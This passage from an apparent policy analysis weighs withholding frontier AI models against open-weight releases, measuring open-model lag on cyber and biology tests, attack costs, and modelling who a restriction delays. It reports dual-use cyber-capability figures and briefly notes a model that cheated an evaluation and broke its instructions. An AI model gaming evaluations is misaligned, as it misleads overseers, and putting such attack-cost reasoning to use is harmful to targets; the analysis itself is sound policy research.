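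Companies have already written this reasoning into their rules. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their safety policies to risk relative to competitors' models. The least careful company could end up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI partly guards against this by promising to stay more protective than the rival whose release prompted it to change its safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

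None of this justifies keeping a restriction that has stopped working. If criminals really can switch to an equivalent model, one company's filters no longer prevent much harm, even if total harm has risen sharply. A company deciding whether to keep a filter should compare its model with the substitutes available today. A government deciding whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous needs a fixed baseline instead, and would have to act before the first open release of a model with a new ability.

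### Chinese models and the open-weights letter

Saxe also thinks American companies are abandoning the market for open-weight models to China. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI work in democracies runs on models that Beijing indirectly controls and that have permission to execute commands on companies' servers. He admits that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers, but he thinks dependence on China is a much greater danger. He also doubts that the American and Chinese governments could ever cooperate well enough to stop capabilities from spreading.

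The developer can't monitor or recall a model file, so "control" is too strong a word. The concern must be about behaviour that training has already put into the model, and there is some evidence for it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones, and several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

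The same brief says that Chinese companies have become the default source of open-weight models worldwide, but it mostly gives reasons other than temporary safeguards. Developers choose Chinese models largely for their price, and American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The leading American laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that they release open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. A few months' delay for testing would fit easily into such a schedule. Wider access to a closed model wouldn't win back customers who want to run a model on their own machines.

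China may not keep supplying these models either. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on them. He doubted that the Chinese government would be comfortable for long with its companies releasing powerful models to the public when their safeguards are easy to remove.

The strategic argument has a lot of industry support. On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and by 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few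 closed models creates single points of failure.

Most of the signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains that Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells chips and benefits from every additional model that needs them. Lü Qian (2026) reported for the Chinese business daily Yicai that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. Lü also notes that Microsoft is hedging its large stake in OpenAI by hosting open models, and that investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that can't afford to train their own. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which know the defender's side of the problem, also signed. So did Corridor, the firm of Alex Stamos, who had said defenders had about six months.

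Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not. It has the opposite interest, since cheap open-weight models compete with the access it sells, and it was preparing to list its shares. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thought these tests, rather than assumptions, should determine whether a release favours defenders. He gave the example of biology, where he fears an attacker could work quickly while a defence takes years.

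The letter concerns open weights, so a company can sign it while restricting its own closed models. OpenAI, for example, signed it but still reserves some cyber models for approved users. The 270 signatures are therefore evidence of wide opposition to government limits on open models, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic should have held back Mythos Preview.

Some of this dispute is about values. Saxe would accept better-equipped criminals in exchange for less dependence on China, and no measurement can show that he is wrong. People can also reasonably disagree about whether a private company should decide who counts as a defender. But much of the argument turns on facts:

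- How many months pass before an open-weight model matches a restricted one in real attacks, as well as on tests?
- Which attackers switch to a substitute, which ones wait, and which give up?
- Do defenders with early access get repairs onto people's machines before attackers have the same abilities, or do they mainly find flaws faster than anyone can fix them?
- Does the balance between attack and defence differ for biological weapons, encryption, fraud and persuasion?
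- How much legitimate work do restrictions block, and do the people affected move to Chinese models?
- Do governments and the operators of critical infrastructure do anything with the extra time?

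## How long the head start lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has made the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

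### Why AISI's two tests give different lags

Each of AISI's 70 narrow tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Every model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

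AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can carry out a single long attack. The model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models for hacking even when it was new.

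The lag is probably longer on the network because each step depends on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck partway never reaches the rest. On the narrow tasks, a model can fail one and still pass the next. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long job going. AISI trusts this result less than the narrow-task result because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

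The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the same month, with the weights due to follow by 27 July. AISI tested it jointly with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The size of the lag depends on the measure used. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of AISI's ten runs in April, so open-weight models were less than four months behind in achieving a first completion. In average progress, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which had reached step 16 and was nearly six months old. The strongest American models were averaging 28.5 steps by then.

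Kimi K3 was weaker still at building attacks from known flaws. ExploitBench tests this on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's estimate of six to seven months comes from an index built by the research group Epoch AI, which combines about 15 cyber tests, mostly of building attacks, according to the online notes of jc-aiwiki (2026). That lag puts GLM-5.3 at the level reached in January or February, so it had not caught up with Mythos Preview on this index. Yet Fasano and colleagues wrote in September, five months after announcing Mythos Preview, that similarly capable models "have now arrived". These claims can both be right,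 because Fasano and colleagues were concerned with whether GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, while the index reflects how well models do across many tests. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. Axios gave GLM-5.3's score as 84.5%. The five-month figure is safer for planning where one working attack is enough to do the damage.

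### Other yardsticks, other lags

For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The most recent figures, from 3 December, are in Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counts the days from the public release of the first closed model with at least the same score on a common index to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. By 3 December they were 93 and 177 days behind, because an open-weight model falls another day behind every day after its release. Earlier flagship models had been 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind, so the lag has not fallen steadily.

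Raschka's method is less suited to judging a restriction, because it ignores closed models that the public can't use. Suppose a company gives a model to defenders in April and to everyone in June, and an open-weight equivalent appears in July. The method would give a lag of one month, even though the defenders had a three-month head start.

The estimated lag can depend more on the test than on the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind on a popular general index, the smallest gap on record, while CAISI (2026) put the same model about 8 months behind. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model's general ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber ability was similar to that of one from February 2026.

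| Test | Lag of GLM-5.2 | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | 6 months | 8 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| Simulated network (AISI) | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |

Estimates of the lag probably differ partly because some rely on public tests. Developers can train towards these tests, and the answers can leak into training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 42% and 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. A lag estimated from public tests alone is therefore likely to be too short.

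The lag also moves in cycles. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading company found a better way to build models and pulled ahead. Other companies then worked out what it had done. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the era before. Three eras are limited evidence, but they suggest that the lag is longest just after a breakthrough, which is also when a company is most likely to restrict a model.

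### Biology

No published estimate of the lag in biology appears to be as well supported as AISI's estimate for cyber, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The closest estimate comes from the safety nonprofit SaferAI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to plan with, but GLM-5.2 came out two months after those models, so if it was still behind them, the lag was longer than two months.

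In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, so its cyber comparison of the two models can't be based on full runs of the same test. CAISI's results were a little more favourable to GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the request lacked that framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded these answers for detail but not for correctness, so its biology test measures how willing the model is to help, not how much help it could give.

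Biology tests can also understate the lag between open-weight and closed models. *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), from the blog Intelligibberish, points out that scores on two common tests, LAB-Bench and the WMD Proxy benchmark, are close to the maximum. Once every good model gets nearly everything right, the measured lag shrinks towards zero whatever the real difference is. The same thing has happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a difference well within the margin of error. Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it tests written troubleshooting and not whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Uplift trials come closer to testing that. Until someone runs them on open-weight and closed models side by side, a general lag of two to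 eight months is only the best available guess for biology.

### From a test to a real attack

A lag on a test can overstate how long a restriction protects anyone. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Better tools can also make up for a weaker model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep that measured how well AI systems found one common type of website flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. An attacker may therefore gain more by building good tools than by waiting for the next model.

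Further training can also bring the date forward, as it did with GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. Once weights are public, other people can try this too. Someone who steals a closed model's weights faces no lag.

Three other factors make the protection last longer than the test suggests. A model may be able to do a task but not reliably, as with Kimi K3, which succeeded in only one of ten runs. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions in a separate evaluation. Finally, running a large model takes equipment. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud, which a criminal can rent but has to know how to use.

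The practical size of the lag also depends on how fast models are improving. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's estimate from February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If $L$ is the lag and $d$ is the doubling time, closed models can handle tasks longer than open-weight ones by a factor of

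$$r = 2^{L/d}.$$

If open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 months, frontier models would manage tasks 1.8 times as long, or 2.8 times as long if the lag is 7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the task-length trend used for these estimates, so the gap in the spring of 2026 was probably larger.

### What a run costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, which partly makes up for their lower reliability. AISI calculated what its tests would cost at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who rents chips to avoid monitoring may pay more or less than these prices,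 which are for the developers' hosted services.

The cost difference is similar for ordinary work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* says GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says it can cost as little as a quarter as much. For the newer models, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports costs per task of $0.68 for GLM-5.3, $0.84 for Kimi K3 and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored only slightly higher.

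Low prices let an attacker keep trying. If Kimi K3 completes the simulated attack one time in ten and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.9^n$, which reaches 90% after 22 runs. Even at $85 a run, the price AISI calculated for Opus, 22 runs would cost about $1,900. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 that needed only $1,000 of computing. But nobody monitors AISI's simulated network, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A company that notices break-ins might lock the attacker out after the first few failures, and reliability would then matter much more than price.

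### Why the lag varies, and whether withholding a model lengthens it

Developers catch up fastest on the abilities they choose to train. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. This works well for hacking because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded, and the model can try thousands of times. Checking advice on growing a virus takes a laboratory and days of waiting, which might make the lag in biology longer. But a lot of biological knowledge is in published papers that every developer can train on, which might make it shorter. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

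Withholding a model might lengthen the lag by denying rivals its outputs to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this explanation for why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building attacks. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Moonshot could have collected many of Fable's answers about programming but few about hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

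This conjecture depends on an allegation. Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on training Kimi K3 to hack, which would produce the same scores. The Decoder argues that the joint government test supports the distillation theory, because the American models showed strong hacking skills once the testers switched off their safeguards. That result shows that the safeguards were hiding skills worth copying, but it doesn't show that Moonshot would have copied those skills without them.

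GLM-5.3 is evidence that filters can't delay a determined developer for long. Z.ai had the model only a month after Kimi K3, and it did much better on cybersecurity tasks. A model can practice on real security flaws without a rival's outputs. Z.ai may still have had some help, since Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

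Keeping a model from the public should work better than filtering it, because rivals then get no outputs and can't study how the product behaves. Cloutier and colleagues think that studying released products is one of the ways rivals catch up. But rivals can still learn from an announcement what is possible. In June, when the public had never had access to Mythos Preview, the Chinese company 360 Technology said it had built its own version, though the only evidence is the company's statement. Measuring how many months withholding adds would require comparing similar abilities that companies did and didn't withhold, and there are too few cases so far.

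### When open-weight models might match GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that, unlike The Last Ones, has hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run and did original security research in the process. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

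Adding a measured lag to a closed model's release date gives a rough date for an open-weight equivalent. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but the ability dates from September or earlier, because GPT-6 Astra also has it and AISI was already publishing results on that model then.

| Lag | Counting from GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Counting from GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI, narrow tasks) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
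| 6 months (Barry, lower figure) | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 7 months (AISI, network; Barry, upper figure) | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 10 months (AISI, upper figure for 2025) | July 2027 | September 2027 |

April 2027 is the most reasonable single guess, because Zero Energy is a network and GPT-6 Astra could already compromise it. Last time, the same method would have predicted a slightly late date. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months pointed to August to November, but Kimi K3 completed it in July. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, however, so if matching GPT-6.2 Astra means succeeding every time, the predicted dates should be later.

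The projection assumes the next lag will resemble the previous ones. AISI says its July result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in the spring. GPT-6 Astra was another big jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured a success rate of 59% on simulated attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. No model had solved anything on that test at the end of 2025, and Kimi K3 had only just started to by July, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Open-weight models could take longer to catch up because they have further to go, although the pattern Cloutier and colleagues found suggests a shorter lag.

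The projection also assumes that somebody will publish the weights. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Fable by the end of 2026, about six months after Fable 5 came out. Chinese export controls or a decision by Z.ai to start charging for its best models could stop such a release.

The Zero Energy result may overstate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If the attack depended on that access, closed models may not yet be able to break into such a network from outside, in which case the lag for that ability hasn't started.

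## Whom a restriction delays, and how to value the months

Suppose that a new AI ability will cause $100 million of expected harm a month once it is widespread, and that a developer can hold it back for six months. (These figures are invented, as are those in the table below.) The delay prevents $600 million of harm. If defenders also spend the six months on work that cuts later harm by 20%, they prevent $20 million of harm in each of the remaining 54 months of a five-year period, or $1.08 billion. The restriction then prevents $1.68 billion of harm in total, so it is worth having if it costs legitimate users less than $280 million for each month they go without the model.

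If the ability does *k* of harm a month, the delay lasts *d* months out of a period of *N*, and preparation removes a share *s* of the later harm, the break-even cost per month is

$$c^* = k\left(1 + s\,\frac{N-d}{d}\right).$$

Almost two thirds of the saving in this example comes from preparation. If nobody prepares, *s* is zero and the restriction breaks even at only $100 million a month.

The 20% is easy to overstate, because it should include only improvements that defenders would not have made anyway. If the developer had released the model immediately and defenders had done the same work in the same six months, they would have suffered $600 million of harm during that time. Harm would then have been 20% lower from month seven, just as with the restriction. The delay would therefore save $600 million, the same as if nobody had prepared. To claim the extra $1.08 billion, supporters of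 a restriction need to show that it leads to work that would not otherwise happen. That isn't obvious, since a few real attacks might persuade a hospital's managers to spend money faster than any warning would.

These values also depend on the five-year period. Over two years, the same 20% is worth only $360 million, and the break-even cost falls to $160 million a month. Two years may be more realistic if newer models will have changed the threat by then.

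The calculations so far apply only if the restriction stops every attacker. If the attackers responsible for half the harm already have a substitute, the delay itself prevents half as much of it.

| Assumption | Harm prevented | Break-even cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker waits; extra preparation cuts later harm by 20% | $1.68 billion | $280 million |
| Half the harm comes from attackers who don't wait; same preparation | $1.38 billion | $230 million |
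| Every attacker waits; no extra preparation | $600 million | $100 million |
| Half the harm comes from attackers who don't wait; no extra preparation | $300 million | $50 million |

The table still counts the harm to defenders only as lost convenience. A defender who has to wait longer than the attacker is harmed more than that, and simple arithmetic on months can't measure the additional harm.

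### Three groups and four policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model's weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers become more numerous as public access gets cheaper and easier. The defenders are a large, scattered population of software maintainers and organisations, many short of money.

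The developer already has the model and chooses between four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach the model only through the developer's service or by approval;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model immediately and the developer publishes the weights after a time $\tau$;
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

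Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate $\lambda_S$ and defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$. The average wait is $1/\lambda$, so a rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year. Commey assumes that the waits are exponentially distributed, so a group that has searched for ten months is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today. Rates for separate routes add together. If theft alone would take an attacker two years on average (0.5 a year) and a rival's release eight months (1.5 a year), the attacker's total rate is 2 a year.

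A substitute counts only when the group can use it for the task in question. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital could download the weights on the day of release but be unable to use them. This is one reason to expect $\lambda_D$ to be lower than $\lambda_S$, even though everyone can download an open-weight model from the same date.

Commey ranks the policies by the welfare of society as a whole. For a policy $r$,

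$$W(r)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b_r(t)-H_r(t)\,]\,dt-I_r .$$

Here $b_r$ is the ordinary benefit of having the model in use, including privacy and competition, and $H_r$ is the harm at each moment. The discount rate $\rho$ gives less weight to the distant future. $I_r$ is a one-time loss, mostly for the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Harm has two parts:

$$H_r(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(\Delta_r(t))\big]+m_r,\qquad \Delta_r(t)=\Delta_0+q_S X_S(t)-(q_D+\eta n_r)X_D(t).$$

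The term $m_r$ is misuse by opportunistic attackers. $\Delta_r$ is the gap in capability between sophisticated attackers and defenders, which starts at $\Delta_0$. $X_S$ switches from 0 to 1 when sophisticated attackers get the ability, and $X_D$ does the same for defenders. $q_S$ and $q_D$ are how much the ability helps each group. The defenders' side has an extra term because more defenders cover more kinds of software. Their number is $n_r$, and $\eta$ measures how much this coverage adds. The function $h$ curves upwards, so a large gap does disproportionately more damage than a small one.

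### Who gains from a restriction, and who from a release

Commey's Proposition 1 measures how long each group can expect to have the ability while the developer restricts it. A group that finds a substitute at time $T$ keeps it from then on, which is worth $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$ in discounted years. Averaging over the possible waits gives

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i+\rho)} .$$

This rises with $\lambda_i$, so a restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the ability than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S>\lambda_D$. Commey calls this access inversion. It formalizes Saxe's complaint that the people a restriction targets get around it sooner than the people it should protect.

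The size of the advantage matters as well as its direction. In Commey's baseline, the discount rate is 0.35, and attackers wait just over a year on average while defenders wait about 17 months. By the formula, attackers have the ability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, a difference of about two discounted months over the whole future.

Vetted access can remove the inversion for some defenders by eliminating their wait, but the inversion remains for those without access. Project Glasswing, for example, gave Mythos Preview to large American firms but not to independent security researchers or any Chinese company (Mosk 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

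Proposition 2 asks how much an immediate release would add to each group's expected ability by a chosen date $\bar t$. A release gives everyone the ability, but some would have found a substitute by then anyway. The chance that a group would still be without one is $e^{-\lambda_i \bar t}$, so the release adds

$$\Delta C_i(\bar t)=q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i \bar t}.$$

If an ability is equally useful to everyone, with $q=1$, and sophisticated attackers wait six months for it on average, a release adds 0.14 to their expected ability at a date one year ahead. For defenders at Commey's baseline rate, it adds 0.50, over three times as much. On these numbers, Saxe is right about spies and professional criminals.

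The result is different for opportunistic attackers. Commey suggests that the rate at which they find substitutes on their own may be close to zero, in which case a release adds nearly the full 1. Even if somebody sold them a packaged tool after two years on average, the release would still add 0.61. A release therefore helps petty criminals most, excluded defenders a fair amount and spy agencies little. Comparing the policies requires deciding how much damage each group does, or prevents, with a unit of ability. A thousand petty fraudsters may do more or less harm than one well-run ransomware gang.

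The defenders' advantage can disappear for other reasons. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2, a release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Commey shows that a release can add more to attackers even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (2 a year against 0.5), if the ability is five times as useful for attack as for defence.

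Proposition 3 finds the point at which releasing the weights becomes better than controlled access. Commey simplifies the damage to a straight line, in which each unit of attackers' ability does $\alpha$ of harm. The advantage of release over control is then

$$\Psi(\lambda_S)=\Psi(0)+\frac{\alpha q_S}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_S+\rho}.$$

It always grows as attackers find substitutes faster, because the restriction prevents less and less of their harm. $\Psi(0)$ is the advantage of release in a world where they never find one, and it is usually negative. Let $\theta$ be the size of that disadvantage divided by $\alpha q_S/\rho$, the total harm the attackers would do if they had the ability from the first day. If $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, release overtakes control at the rate

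$$\lambda_S^*=\rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

With $\rho=0.35$ and $\theta=0.75$, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if sophisticated attackers wait less than about eleven months. With $\theta=0.9$, the threshold is 3.15 a year, and release is better only if they wait less than about four months. AISI's measured lag of 4 to 7 months falls between these two limits. People who agree about the lag can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree modestly about how bad a release would otherwise be.

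If $\theta$ is 1 or more, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, because opportunistic misuse or the permanence of the release does too much harm. If release is better even at $\lambda_S=0$, the ordinary benefits of open weights are large enough to justify it on their own. The threshold also falls when wide participation makes defenders more productive, provided that a release brings in many more of them.

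In the extreme case, a state already has an equivalent model. Restricting the developer's model does not reduce what that state can do, so the restriction is justified only if it stops opportunistic attackers or avoids some irreversible loss. Commey's comparison then does not include $\lambda_S$.

### Whether defenders finish in time

Early access helps defenders only if they turn it into working protection. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, stresses that for software this means an update that users have installed. Let $T_P$ be the time a selected defender needs to reach that stage, which averages $1/\mu$ years. The defender has a real head start if $T_P$ is shorter than both the time the attacker needs to get a substitute and the time until public release, $\tau$.

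Commey's formula for the chance of this takes only a few steps. The probability density of finishing at exactly time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}$. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute at that moment is $e^{-\lambda_S t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment in the window gives

$$\int_0^{\tau}\mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda_S t}\,dt=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

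The fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda_S)$ is the defender's chance of finishing first if there were no time limit. The bracketed expression is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose attackers take six months on average to find a substitute ($\lambda_S=2$) and the window lasts half a year. A fix that takes a month to deploy on average ($\mu=12$) has about an 86% chance of being in time. The chance is 14% for a defence that takes two years ($\mu=0.5$) and 6% for one that takes five years ($\mu=0.2$). The table also shows what happens after one change to these assumptions.

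| Average time to deploy | Half-year window | Window of a full year | Attackers wait a year on average | Defenders work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 86% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Two years | 14% | 18% | 18% | 26% |
| Five years | 6% | 8% | 8% | 12% |

Doubling the length of the restriction does nothing for the fast fix and little for the slow defences, because attackers probably have a substitute by the second half of the year. In Commey's example, attackers find a substitute in three months on average and defenders need two years, so even an endless restriction gives defenders only a one in nine chance of finishing first. Slow defences benefit most from speeding up the defenders. Spending on deployment may therefore improve safety more than another six months of restriction, although no doubling brings a five-year defence close to safety.

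The exponential assumption distorts these figures in both directions. It gives attackers a 15% chance of finding a substitute within the first month, which is plausible for theft but not for training a rival model. If no attacker could get a substitute until an open-weight model appeared exactly six months later, the chances would be over 99%, 22% and 10%. But the assumption also allows a five-year project to finish in a few weeks by luck. A vaccine programme with several sequential stages can't do that, so its true chance of finishing within six months is probably close to zero.

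The formula also counts a defence that arrives one day late as a failure. That may be right for a single catastrophic attack, but it's too harsh for a steady stream of break-ins, since a late fix still stops every later break-in.

A more serious problem for software is that $\mu$ stays constant no matter how much work the defenders have. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead treats repairs as a queue with limited capacity, in which an overloaded team also gets worse at deciding what to repair first. If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and its new AI model finds 30, then after six months 60 flaws are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue waits three months before anyone starts on it. Early access to a model that finds flaws can therefore delay the deployment it was meant to speed up.

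### Choosing the length of the delay

Software security had a similar problem long before AI. A person who finds a flaw in a program can tell the world immediately or give the maker time to fix it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long the maker should get, given that the length of the delay affects how quickly and how well it works. The best policy is between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, because the maker needs time to write a fix but has little reason to hurry without a deadline. The industry settled on about 90 days, and Project Zero still used that limit in 2025.

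Commey points out that a defender-first window has the same structure. The attacker's substitute corresponds to an independent discovery of the flaw, and deployment by the selected defenders corresponds to the maker's fix. But the deadline works less well for AI. A software company that misses a 90-day deadline faces embarrassment over its own product, whereas the hospitals that suffer when a restriction ends never agreed to a timetable and may not know one exists. The developer also doesn't fully control the end date. It can extend the window after the first open-weight equivalent appears, but by then the extension stops very few attackers from getting the ability.

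Protected periods for software flaws are becoming less reliable, because they work only while nobody else finds the same flaw. In 2026 a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux systems over a flaw named Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours, before any of the makers had a fix ready. In an April message on Openwall's website (Openwall, 2026), a software maintainer was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is trivial for others to find, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. A higher rate of rediscovery affects an embargo in the same way that a higher $\lambda_S$ affects a restriction. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) similarly finds that disclosing a flaw can be the best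 policy only when attackers could easily find new flaws themselves.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply the disclosure problem to AI more directly in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a laboratory decides how long defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Each week, the defender can try to find a flaw, write a fix, test it or ship it. Once the fix ships, users install it gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an attack, and can also study a released fix to work out what the flaw was.

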